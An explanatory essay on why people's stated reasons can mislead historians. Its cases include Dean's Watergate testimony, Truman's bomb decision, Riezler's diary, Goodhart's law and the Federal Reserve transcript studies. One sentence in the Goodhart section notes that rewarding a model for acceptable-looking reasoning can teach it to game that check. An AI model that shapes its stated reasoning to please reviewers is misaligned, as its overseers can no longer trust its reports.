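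Dean's errors mostly favoured him. They gave him the President's praise and a larger part in events. The warning he wrongly claimed to have given in September made him look uneasy about the cover-up, when he had in fact been pleased with it. Neisser doesn't think Dean was simply lying. The real conversation of 15 September incriminated Nixon as much as Dean's version did, and when a senator pressed Dean on whether Nixon had said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean admitted that he couldn't recall it. Neisser thinks Dean remembered the meeting as he felt it should have gone, but leaves open whether he changed some details deliberately.

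Dean was still right about the main facts. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it and wanted it to succeed, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser proposed that Dean had taken what many conversations had in common and remembered it as particular scenes. He coined the word "repisodic" for such memories. On this view, people are more likely to be right about what happened repeatedly, or what they rehearsed, than about what someone said on one occasion. Neisser had only one witness and two usable transcripts, and he guessed that Dean was more self-centred than most. Still, someone who says "I was worried about the cost for months" may deserve more trust than someone who says "I decided at the meeting in March, because of the cost."

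### Why memories of motives change

Dean's imaginary warning looks like hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how far they foresaw it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested this in *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975). Before Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students how probable various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the students to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a minister whose policy fails can sincerely remember grave doubts that he barely felt, and present them as the reason he resigned.

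People also remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they really were. George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked American high-school students what they thought of busing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later the students discussed it in small groups, where a student working for the experimenters argued persuasively against whatever view the group held. Many changed their minds. They then recalled their original answers as close to their new opinions, even though the experimenters had said they would check. Students who had not joined a discussion remembered their answers accurately.

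Einstein's later recollections fit this pattern. He had come to think that experiments matter less to discovery than he once believed, and he remembered them as having mattered less to him in 1905. The busing experiment shows that a sincere person's story can change in this way within weeks, though it can't show that this is why Einstein's did.

### Recollection against reconstruction

Someone's honest recollection of their reasons can differ from a sound reconstruction of what caused their decision without either being wrong. If Holton is right, Einstein rejected Lorentz's theory partly because it seemed artificial, and it seemed artificial partly because Lorentz had adjusted it to fit Michelson and Morley's result. Einstein could then truthfully say that the experiment was not his reason, even though it helped to cause his decision.

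Agents also know things that left no trace. Einstein recalled that at 16 he had imagined chasing a beam of light, and that the paradox he found in this eventually led him to relativity. If no letter or draft from the time mentioned it, a historian who accepted only documents would miss what may have been an important part of the story. Other memories can be checked against records. In Kyoto, Einstein credited a friend with helping him, and he had thanked that friend, Michele Besso, in the 1905 paper.

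Reconstructions can also be incomplete or distorted by hindsight. Between late 1899 and 1901, the letters to Marić contain nothing about the physics of moving bodies, and a newly found letter from those months could change van Dongen's account. Michelson and Morley's experiment was one of 13 in the article Einstein read, but it now seems an obvious cause of relativity because it has become one of the most famous in physics.

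Documents from the time are usually more reliable than the agent about dates, the order of events and who said what. The agent is often the better source on which thoughts crossed their mind, especially if the account is early, unflattering and consistent with the surviving documents. Neither is reliable on how much each reason mattered. Einstein was probably right that the puzzle about magnets mattered to him, since he opened the 1905 paper with it, but his estimate 50 years later of how little Michelson had mattered is much weaker evidence. After the war, President Harry Truman and his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, gave accounts defending the atomic bombings. Accounts like these, which defend a disputed decision, are weaker still until someone has compared them with documents from the time.

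## How much do diaries and private papers reveal?

Historians usually can't question the people they study, so they have to reconstruct their reasons from what they left behind. In *The Idea of History*, the English philosopher R. G. Collingwood explains how, using an emperor's edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman laws. To understand the edict rather than just translate it, a historian has to picture the emperor's situation as he saw it, work out what he could have done about it, and see the reasons for choosing one course over another. Collingwood calls this re-enacting the emperor's thought.

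Collingwood doesn't name a particular edict, but a law that Constantine issued in 332 can serve as an example. Landowners caught with another estate's runaway tenant farmer had to send him back and pay his tax for the time they had kept him. If Constantine was worried about revenue because tenants who moved were hard to tax, the law was a sensible response. Giving landowners a reason to turn fugitives away was cheaper than sending officials after every one.

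Collingwood also claimed that a historian who succeeds performs the very same act of thought as the emperor, not just a similar one. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, tries to make sense of this claim, which he says other philosophers have mostly ignored or rejected. A more practical worry for a historian is whether the reasoning she has worked out was ever Constantine's. Collingwood accepted that thinking a past thought again is not yet history, because the historian must also know that she is re-enacting it.

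In the 1950s the Canadian philosopher William Dray put the idea in plainer terms. He called an explanation rational if it sets out the agent's beliefs, aims and principles and shows that, given these, the act was the thing to do. One of his examples is Louis XIV, who stopped threatening Holland in the summer of 1688 and so left William of Orange free to invade England. This was a disaster for Louis, but he had expected a landing to start a long civil war in England, which would have kept both countries busy while he fought in Germany. The historian doesn't have to share this belief, but she must be able to reason from it to the same decision.

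A coherent line of reasoning may not be the one the agent followed. Constantine might have issued his law because powerful landowners were complaining about losing their workers, which would explain the law as well as the tax problem does. Dray accepted that a historian can work through a calculation perfectly and still be wrong, and he expected her to build it from letters, speeches and dispatches. But he also advised her to look for unusual beliefs that would explain an act that seems to make no sense. A historian who looks hard enough will often find such beliefs, whether or not the agent acted on them.

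### Are people more honest in private?

People often choose between two such calculations by trusting what the agent said in private over what he said in public. A politician making a speech has voters to please, and it seems natural that he would speak more frankly in a closed meeting or a diary.

O'Mahoney, whose 2015 article on method supplied the earlier tariff example, argues that people are not systematically more candid in private. They want things from each other in closed meetings too. For example, a minister might want to admit refugees because she pities them, but tell a hard-headed cabinet that admitting them will embarrass a rival state. A historian who trusts the minutes over her public speech about compassion will get her motive wrong. Diarists can also write for their grandchildren, or to think better of themselves.

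O'Mahoney proposes judging a claim about someone's reasons by consilience, which means that independent kinds of evidence support the same explanation. If the government that raised a tariff on steel wanted to punish a foreign rival, it would probably exempt friendly countries and offer to drop the tariff in return for a concession. If it wanted to protect its steelmakers, it would tax cheap steel from every country and keep the tariff after the rival gave way. What ministers said in cabinet is one more piece of evidence, with no special authority. Because the evidence must also be independent, five ministers who repeat the same briefing note count as one source.

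### The atomic bomb decision

On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, and three days later it destroyed much of Nagasaki with another. Between the two attacks, the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. Japan offered to surrender on 10 August, on condition that the emperor kept his position.

Few historians who work on the relevant papers now accept as it stands the familiar account that President Harry Truman weighed the atomic bomb against a bloody invasion of Japan and chose the bomb as the lesser evil. They disagree about what should replace it.

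- Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), and at greater length in a 1995 book, that American leaders knew they could probably end the war without either the bomb or an invasion. He thinks they used the bomb largely to strengthen their hand against the Soviet Union.
- Barton Bernstein, in articles from the 1970s onwards, argued that they used it because they had always assumed they would. They wanted to end the war quickly and save American lives, and impressing the Soviets was a bonus.
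- Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *Racing the Enemy* (2005), described a race in which Truman hoped to force Japan to surrender before Stalin could join the war.
- Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb. The one major decision he did make concerned the target, and he misunderstood it.

Truman kept a journal that July at Potsdam, near Berlin, where he was meeting Stalin and Churchill. According to American Heritage (1980), the historian Robert Ferrell found it in early 1979 with an archivist's help, written on scraps that included White House stationery and notepaper from the ship that had taken Truman to Europe. Alperovitz therefore couldn't have shaped his 1965 theory to fit it. Though private, the journal may not have been secret, because the Truman Library's *Planning for the Postwar World* lists it in a file under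 the names of Mr and Mrs Charles Ross, and Ross was Truman's press secretary. The label doesn't show when or why Truman parted with the pages, but it is a reason not to assume that he wrote only for himself.

On 17 July Truman wrote that Stalin would enter the war on 15 August, and that this would finish Japan. The Truman Library Institute says the entry expresses relief, since Truman had wanted Stalin's help. The next day he wrote that he believed Japan would surrender before Russia entered the war, once the bomb appeared over Japanese cities.

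Hasegawa and Alperovitz can both quote the second entry, but it is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because Truman was predicting when Japan would surrender and would have made the same prediction whether he was racing Stalin or only wanted the war to end. The first entry is more useful. If Truman thought that a Soviet attack would finish Japan in August, he did not believe that his only alternative to the bomb was the invasion his generals had planned for November. This counts against the familiar account, but it doesn't show which of the historians who reject that account is right.

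Truman's attitude to Soviet help may also have changed within the week. On 21 July he received a full report on the first atomic test, and Stimson, his Secretary of War, noted in his diary how much it had cheered Truman up. Two days later Stimson recorded that Truman wanted to know whether the army still needed the Russians. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought it did not. Truman's question is more likely from someone trying to keep Stalin out of the war than from someone who cared only about ending it, so it slightly favours Hasegawa's view.

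The evidence about James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, is much clearer. His aide Walter Brown wrote in his diary on 24 July that Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Japan surrender before Russia could join in defeating it and press its claims against China. Brown had little reason to invent this, and his entry records an aim, whereas Truman's entry of 18 July records only a prediction. Brown's entry is good evidence that Byrnes wanted to use the bomb partly to limit Soviet gains, but it is only indirect evidence about Truman, who listened to Byrnes but didn't always agree with him.

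Bernstein's best evidence comes from earlier in the war. In September 1944, when the Soviet Union was still a badly needed ally, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after "mature consideration". Officers and scientists were choosing Japanese targets by the spring of 1945, before Byrnes was Secretary of State. If rivalry with Stalin had been the main reason, the plan to use the bomb should have appeared, or at least hardened, as relations with him got worse, but it existed before then. This makes it likely that the United States would have used the bomb even without the rivalry, though it doesn't show that the rivalry played no part.

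The papers also contain surprisingly little evidence of a moment of decision. The order to the air force, dated 25 July, came from General Thomas Handy, acting army chief of staff while Marshall was at Potsdam. He told the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as they were ready. Historians have found no written order from Truman. His note approving a release "when ready" is sometimes mistaken for one, but it referred to a press statement.

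Truman later said that he had ordered the bombing after Japan rejected the Allies' demand for surrender. The Allies issued that demand on 26 July, the day after Handy's order. The dates show that the air force already had its orders when Japan replied, and that it needed no second decision from the President to bomb Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, similarly wrote in his memoir that Truman's decision was not to interfere with existing plans. Truman wrote in his own memoirs that he could still have cancelled the attack if Japan had accepted, so the dates don't prove that the demand was a sham.

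### Did Truman know that Hiroshima was a city?

The most disputed sentence in Truman's diary is from 25 July 1945, when he wrote that he had told Stimson to use the bomb so that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". He added that the target would be purely military. Hiroshima had an army headquarters, but it was a city of about 300,000 people, and the crews aimed at its centre.

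Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July 1945 that the target of the atomic bomb would be "a purely military one". He could have written this for later readers, knowing it was false. Bernstein thought Truman was deceiving himself. Wellerstein thinks Truman believed it, and traces the mistake to an argument about whether to bomb Kyoto.

Kyoto, Japan's old capital, had been at the top of the target list, and Stimson worked hard to remove it. A popular story says he had spent his honeymoon there, but Wellerstein rejects it in *News and Notes* (2023). The story shows how a satisfying motive can spread without evidence. Stimson took the matter to Truman on 24 July. In his diary that day, he recorded a different concern, that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Russians after the war. He added that Truman agreed emphatically.

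Wellerstein believes that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to save Kyoto, and that Truman came away thinking he had chosen a military target over a civilian one, according to a review of Wellerstein's book by the Society for U.S. Intellectual History (S-USIH, 2026). If so, Truman wasn't lying when he told the American public on 9 August that Hiroshima was a military base. Truman's diary entry fits this account well, because he wrote it the day after Stimson's visit. But it also fits self-deception, so historians have to look at how Truman behaved once he knew what had happened.

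On 8 August Stimson showed Truman photographs of the damage to Hiroshima, and noted that Truman spoke of the terrible responsibility it placed on him. The next day Truman answered Senator Richard Russell, who had urged him to bomb Japan harder. He told Russell that he aimed to save American lives, but that he also had "a humane feeling for the women and children in Japan". If Truman had only wanted to please Russell, he would have left that out. On 10 August he forbade anyone to drop another atomic bomb without his permission. Henry Wallace, his Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids".

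The halt is weaker evidence on its own, since Japan had just offered to surrender and a pause would have made sense to any president. But together with the reason Wallace recorded, it suggests that Truman had learned something he didn't like. Wellerstein also argues, in an interview with the American Institute of Physics, that nobody had warned Truman that a second bomb was coming. Handy's order makes this plausible, because it let the air force drop one without asking him.

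But Stimson had told Truman in writing in April that a single bomb could destroy a whole city, so Truman needed only to ask what was in Hiroshima. Wellerstein can reply that knowing what the bomb could do is different from knowing what the air force would aim it at. Even so, Truman may have avoided the question because he preferred not to know the answer, and the papers do not clearly distinguish that from an honest mistake. Wellerstein's reading explains the days after Hiroshima better than the view that Truman knew all along and wrote for posterity, but its advantage over Bernstein's reading is much smaller.

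If Wellerstein is right, Truman's reasons for bombing Hiroshima were reasons for attacking a military base, which the city mostly was not. The people who chose the city had other reasons. In May, a committee that Stimson chaired had agreed that the bombing should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible, and that the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. So different officials had different reasons for bombing Hiroshima. Ending the war soon is the only aim that the papers support attributing to nearly all of them. Limiting Soviet gains was a real reason for Byrnes. It probably appealed to Truman too, but no surviving document shows how much it influenced him.

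### How the official explanation came to be written

Much of the public learned the reasons for the bombing from an article that appeared under Stimson's name in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. By then the bombing had prominent critics. A government survey had concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the bomb, a Soviet attack or a planned invasion. John Hersey's report on six survivors of Hiroshima had filled an issue of the *New Yorker*.

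James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the officials who had advised using the bomb, worried that such criticism would shape how the next generation saw the decision. In September 1946 he wrote to Harvey Bundy, Stimson's former assistant, urging that Stimson reply. Bundy's son McGeorge, who was helping Stimson with his memoirs, did much of the drafting. Groves and others supplied material. Conant read a draft and advised cutting the discussion of whether to let Japan keep its emperor, because it distracted from the main argument. Bernstein pieced this history together from the letters and drafts.

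Stimson quoted real documents in the article, and much of it is accurate. But in his diary for May 1945 he had repeatedly connected the bomb with the coming negotiations with Stalin, and called it a "master card". Almost none of this appeared in the *Harper's* article. The diary proves only that he had the thought, but the article shows that he and his helpers preferred not to discuss it. In 1988 McGeorge Bundy wrote that the article was meant to show that officials had searched carefully for alternatives, and that he now doubted they had searched as deeply as the subject deserved.

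Stimson also wrote that he had been told to expect over a million American casualties from an invasion. The figures that officials gave grew after the war. Those in a military planning paper from June 1945 were lower than those in a speech by Truman that December, the *Harper's* article and Truman's memoirs.

| Date | Source | Expected American losses |
|---|---|---|
| June 1945 | Planning paper | About 40,000 dead, and 193,500 casualties in all |
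| December 1945 | Truman's speech | A quarter of a million young men |
| February 1947 | Stimson's article | Over a million casualties |
| 1955 | Truman's memoirs | Half a million dead |

Casualties include the wounded and missing, so the rows do not all measure the same thing. Larger figures also circulated in 1945. Former President Herbert Hoover warned that an invasion could kill between 500,000 and a million Americans, and Truman asked his advisers for comments. Army planners thought Hoover's figure was far too high. D. M. Giangreco, a military historian, has used such papers to argue that Truman really feared losses on that scale.

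At least once, though, an aide changed a figure to make the story consistent. In early 1953 Truman drafted a letter to an air force historian saying he remembered Marshall predicting a quarter of a million casualties. The aide told Truman that this sounded more reasonable than Stimson's figure, but changed the letter to allow for as many as a million so that it wouldn't conflict with Stimson. Later readers could then take the letter as independent confirmation of the number in Stimson's article.

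The inflated figures show that Truman and Stimson later wanted the decision to look easier to defend than the planners' estimates made it. Saving American lives could still have been a real motive. Truman gave that reason to Senator Russell on 9 August 1945, and 40,000 expected deaths would be enough to move most presidents.

### The loose sheets in Kurt Riezler's diary

Historians disagree about what the papers on the atomic bomb mean, but they mostly trust the dates. Kurt Riezler's diary is harder to use because historians can't be sure when he wrote the most important pages. Riezler was a close adviser to Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914. Karl Dietrich Erdmann published the diary in 1972. In the entries for July 1914, Bethmann fears Russia's growing power. He knows that a move against Serbia could lead to a world war, and supports it anyway as a "leap in the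 dark".

German historians were then arguing fiercely about whether their country's leaders had risked war out of fear or to dominate Europe. Riezler's record of Bethmann's fear is important evidence if he wrote it in July 1914, but worth much less if he added it after Germany's defeat, when Germans were defending themselves against the charge of having started the war.

Riezler kept most of his wartime diary in notebooks, but the entries for July and early August 1914 are on loose sheets. They are longer and read more like a finished account. In 1983 Bernd Sösemann argued in *Historische Zeitschrift* that these pages were a later reworking, and that Erdmann's edition had hidden how serious the problem was. Erdmann defended the diary as authentic in the same volume, and argued that what Riezler wrote about July fitted the other evidence from that month.

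Erdmann's argument is weaker than it seems, because Riezler had been there and was about as likely to get the facts right in 1920 as in 1914. Passages that a later editor would have wanted to remove are more useful. In the entry for 8 July, for instance, Riezler describes Bethmann hoping that Russia or France will back down and that Germany can then split their alliance. This hope soon looked foolish, and Bethmann's willingness to gamble on it was embarrassing for anyone defending him. Such passages probably date from 1914 even if Riezler later recopied the page. But nobody can know what he left out, so the diary is poor evidence that Bethmann did not consider something.

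### What makes a private document strong evidence

A document is much more useful if someone other than its author can prove its date. A writer can revise a diary that he keeps in his desk for 40 years, but he no longer controls a letter once it has reached its recipient. In 2016 Guenther Roth and John Röhl published letters that Riezler had sent to his fiancée from army headquarters. He could not quietly rewrite those, but he went to headquarters only after the war had begun, so they can't settle what he wrote in his diary in July. Proof of date also protects only against later changes. Truman may have written his entry of 25 July that day, exactly as it stands, and still have been deceiving himself.

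Statements that damage the writer's own case or reputation deserve more weight, as the minister's diary entry does. In his 1948 memoirs, Stimson conceded that the United States might have prolonged the war by taking so long to say what would happen to the emperor. Although this is a published recollection from three years later, it is better evidence than many of the private remarks in his diary, because it weakened the case he had made in *Harper's* only a year before. Whether a statement is damaging depends on who reads it, though. A remark about outmanoeuvring Stalin would have embarrassed Byrnes publicly in July 1945, but it made him look shrewd to his colleagues.

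A second diary guards against this only if its writer learned of the person's reasons independently. On 28 July James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, wrote in his diary that Byrnes was most anxious to finish with Japan before the Russians came in. Brown had written nearly the same four days earlier, and there is no sign that either man had seen the other's diary. Together the entries leave little doubt about what Byrnes was saying at Potsdam. But both men got it from Byrnes, so the two diaries are no better evidence than one that he meant it.

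## What happens to a record when its author expects to be judged by it?

Truman could only guess who might read his journal, but some people know who will read their reasons and what that reader hopes to find. Suppose an officer at a public arts fund has to explain in a file why she gave a grant to one theatre rather than another, and she knows an auditor will read the file to check that she chose on merit. She can then cite the theatre's merit even if she chose it because a friend runs it.

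### The origin of Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer the economy by setting targets for the growth of the money supply, which had moved predictably with other economic figures until those relationships broke down. In a first-person account reproduced in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that some weakening was likely anyway after the oil shock, but that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

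At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke. In the same decade, the American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly argued that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from a 1997 essay on university audits: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

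A written reason is also a measure, because the auditor uses it to estimate what moved the officer.

### Four ways a record of reasons can mislead

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines each, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, explains some further. All four can affect the arts fund's files.

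Regressional Goodhart arises because the measure and the thing it measures are imperfectly correlated. Suppose the auditor scores each file by how convincingly it explains the grant. In the simplest model,

M = G + ξ

where M is the score, G is how far merit really guided the decision, and ξ is everything else that affects the score, such as the officer's skill as a writer. If G and ξ are independent, follow the same bell curve and vary equally, a file that scores 20 points above average owes only 10 of those points, on average, to merit. An auditor who picks out the best files will overestimate how well their authors decided, even if nobody has tried to impress her. She can correct for this by discounting high scores.

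Discounting works less well if a few officers write extraordinarily well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect when ξ follows a bell curve. But when extreme values of ξ are common enough compared with extreme values of G, the correlation reverses among the top scores. The most convincing files would then tend to come from officers who paid less attention to merit.

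Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. An officer who lists five reasons for a grant has probably thought harder than one who lists two. But if a file lists 40, someone may have assembled them afterwards to defend a decision that was already being challenged. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because an auditor can't learn to expect it from ordinary files.

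Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it. Careful officers tend to mention the applications they rejected. If the director therefore orders everyone to add a paragraph about rejected applications, every file will contain one, but officers may not have considered those applications any more seriously. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from AI training. If long answers are better only because informative answers tend to be long, rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

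In adversarial Goodhart, the author manipulates the measure on purpose. The officer who favours her friend finds out which phrases satisfy the auditor and uses them. Lawyers coach managers to do something similar when dismissing an employee, and AI developers can encourage similar behaviour in a model if they reward it for reasoning that looks acceptable.

### How much evidence the auditor loses

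Suppose the auditor looks for a specific explanation of why the winning theatre was better than the runner-up. Suppose also that 60% of files contain one when merit was the officer's real reason, but only 10% do when it was not, since an officer who is helping a friend has little to say about merit and doesn't expect anyone to check. The likelihood ratio is then 60 / 10, or 6. If the auditor starts from even odds, finding the explanation raises the probability that merit was the real reason to about 86%.

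Now the fund announces that it will judge officers by their files. Honest officers take more trouble, and 90% of their files contain the explanation. Officers with other motives learn to write it too, and it appears in 80% of their files. The ratio falls to 90 / 80, or 1.125, and the same explanation now raises the probability that the officer is honest from 50% to only about 53%.

In 100 honest files and 100 dishonest ones, the auditor would have found 70 explanations before the new policy, 10 of them false. Now she finds 170, 80 of them false. The files look much better, so she may well conclude that the policy has worked. If she still trusts an explanation as much as she used to, she will be 86% confident that it is true when she should be 53% confident.

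The damage comes entirely from the dishonest officers. If only the honest ones had responded to the announcement, the rates would have been 90% and 10%, and the explanation would have become better evidence than before, with a ratio of 9. Judging people by their records can therefore make the records more or less informative, depending on who changes what they write and by how much.

### The Federal Reserve's secret transcripts

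An accident at the US central bank allowed economists to study such a change in real records. Since the 1970s, staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. Staff did record over them, but first typed a nearly verbatim transcript and kept a copy.

Most members learned of the copies in October 1993, when a committee of the House of Representatives was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Alan Greenspan, the Chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Historians can now compare what members said when they thought no verbatim record would survive with what they said once they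 knew the public would read it.

Committee members already knew that their formal votes were public. For *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. In her corrected figures, voting members voiced disagreement 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Some members therefore argued for one rate and voted for another. Meade suggests that they may have objected only slightly, thought that open splits would weaken the Fed, or wanted to support the Chairman because he had to defend the decision before Congress. Even before anyone knew about the transcripts, a vote in favour was weak evidence that a member agreed.

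In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) asked whether the discussion itself became more like the votes. They compared how often members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals before and after the discovery, using 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997. Members voiced less disagreement afterwards. An earlier version under the same title (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) reported this both for the interest rate itself and for the committee's "bias", its stated leaning towards raising or cutting rates in future.

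This simple comparison can't rule out other causes. The economy also changed after 1993, and members may have had less to disagree about. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) examined a longer period, 1970 to 2008, and adjusted for forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment. It counted a member as disagreeing if the rate he recommended was at least a quarter of a percentage point from the Chairman's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time before the discovery. Afterwards their rate fell by about 10 percentage points, and the regional presidents' rate fell by about four.

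### Better preparation and more conformity

Economists expect publicity to make people who are building a reputation prepare more thoroughly (discipline) and avoid standing out in case they are wrong (conformity). Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for both effects in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. The study covers the four years before and after the discovery, and follows the members who were serving when it happened.

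They treated two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, usually from prepared notes. In the second, Greenspan said what he wanted to do about interest rates, and the others responded. Discipline should be easier to see in the first part and conformity in the second.

Hansen and colleagues counted each member's words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used an algorithm that sorts words into topics by which words tend to occur together, and estimates how much of a member's speech belongs to each topic. One topic consists mostly of words about inflation. They used Meade's data to identify which topics were associated with disagreement, then used those topics to estimate how likely each member was to go along with Greenspan at each meeting.

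They compared members with different amounts of experience to separate the effect of publicity from changes in the economy. Someone who has worked at the Fed for 20 years already has a reputation, while a newcomer still has to earn one. If concern for reputation was behind the changes, newcomers should have changed more. A recession would affect everybody at the same meeting, so this comparison removes its effect.

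| Part of the meeting | Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for members with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Numbers | +53% | +48% |
| Interest rates | Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Interest rates | Statements | −16% | −34% |
| Interest rates | Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Interest rates | Numbers | +45% | +78% |

The percentages are relative to the average before the discovery. Members spoke less often but at greater length about interest rates, and they asked fewer questions. Reading out a prepared text would produce this pattern. Part of the average change may have come from the staff, who began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interruptions. But this wouldn't explain why newcomers changed more than their colleagues, unless the staff edited newcomers differently.

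The newcomers showed signs of both discipline and conformity. When discussing the economy, they used more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to experienced members. When discussing interest rates, they covered a narrower range of topics and were 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan.

Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the discovery had happened in October 1990, when nothing relevant had changed, and found almost no statistically significant effects. But in the discussion of the economy, the false date produced an extra rise of 47.5% in newcomers' use of numbers. This rise was not statistically significant, but it was almost the same as the 48% in the table, which makes the real result much less impressive. The evidence that newcomers agreed more with Greenspan is also fragile. It lost significance when the algorithm used 70 topics instead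 of 40, and newcomers did not differ significantly from their colleagues in the disagreements coded by human readers. The fall in statements and questions is more convincing, because it is larger and doesn't depend on the algorithm.

Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whether other members later took up the topics a member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This conclusion is reasonable, but conformity could also raise their measure of influence. A newcomer who learned to talk about Greenspan's favourite topics would seem to influence him whenever he returned to them at the next meeting.

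Members could also have moved their real arguments out of the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had fewer chances to talk with him like this. When Hansen and colleagues left out all the governors except Greenspan, their main results became stronger, so private talks in Washington probably don't account for them.

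### Better decisions can leave worse evidence of motive

Iaryczower and colleagues built a model of how committee members vote when they care about both policy and their reputations, and fitted it to the transcripts. They estimate that publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy on balance, though less likely in booms. The main reason for the overall improvement was that members suppressed their own leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased.

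This is good for the economy, but it makes it harder for a historian to learn what those leanings were. In November 1988, Gerald Corrigan of the New York Fed told Greenspan, "I support your recommendation." In March 2000, the governor Edward Kelley told him, "I agree with your recommendation, Mr. Chairman." The remarks mean nearly the same thing, but Kelley knew that the public would read his. If members who privately disagreed were more likely to voice agreement after 1993, Kelley's remark is weaker evidence than Corrigan's that the speaker was persuaded.

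Publicity can also give people a new audience to please. Iaryczower and colleagues found that after 1993 regional presidents were more inclined to recommend lower rates when unemployment in their own region was above the national average. The transcripts fit both the possibility that the presidents cared more about local workers than before and the possibility that they wanted people at home to see that they cared.

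### Do freedom-of-information laws empty the files?

Committee members couldn't stop the tape recorder, so they could only change what they said. Most officials can also choose to write nothing down, and critics of freedom-of-information laws, which let the public request government documents, often claim that they do. Tony Blair, whose government introduced Britain's law, later called it a serious mistake, partly because he thought ministers and advisers needed to be able to speak frankly in private.

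Researchers have found only limited support for this claim. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover interviewed officials about the British law, which took full effect in 2005, for their book *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010). They found only scattered cases of people writing less because of the law. Email and a shortage of time seemed to have harmed records more. Many officials also thought they would get into more trouble for having no record than for having to release one. In 2012 former ministers and senior officials told the House of Commons Justice Committee that the law had made advice less frank, but the committee could not conclude with any certainty that it had.

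Sweden has had a right of access to official documents since 1766, so its officials have had far longer to adapt to it. In a 2009 collection on open access and empty archives, Kjell Östberg and Fredrik Eriksson were more pessimistic about how this right affects what historians can find in the archives.

All of this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Fed. Nobody secretly recorded British officials before 2005, so researchers can't compare what they wrote with what they said. Researchers rely largely on interviews, but an official who avoids writing things down to evade the law is unlikely to admit it, and a minister who dislikes the law has good reason to say that it does harm. The studies make it unlikely that officials stopped keeping records in general, but they are much less able to detect a few missing notes about the most embarrassing decisions, which are the notes an investigator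 would most want to read.

A gap in the files is also hard to interpret. A missing memo would be good evidence against an official if only those with something to hide stopped writing, but it would show very little if busy and cautious officials stopped as well.

### What still works as evidence

The simplest protection is a record made before its author knew who would read it. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, built a dataset from the committee's transcripts for 1966 to 1990. Until early 1976, members knew that the committee would publish a detailed record of each discussion after about five years. From then until 1993, most of them believed that nobody outside would read their exact words, so the transcripts from those years should be better evidence of what they thought than later ones. Even these transcripts do not record private thoughts,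 because some reserve bank presidents were careful in front of their colleagues years before they knew about the transcripts. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St Louis Fed, said in a 1987 book that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed tended to be more moderate in opposing the governors.

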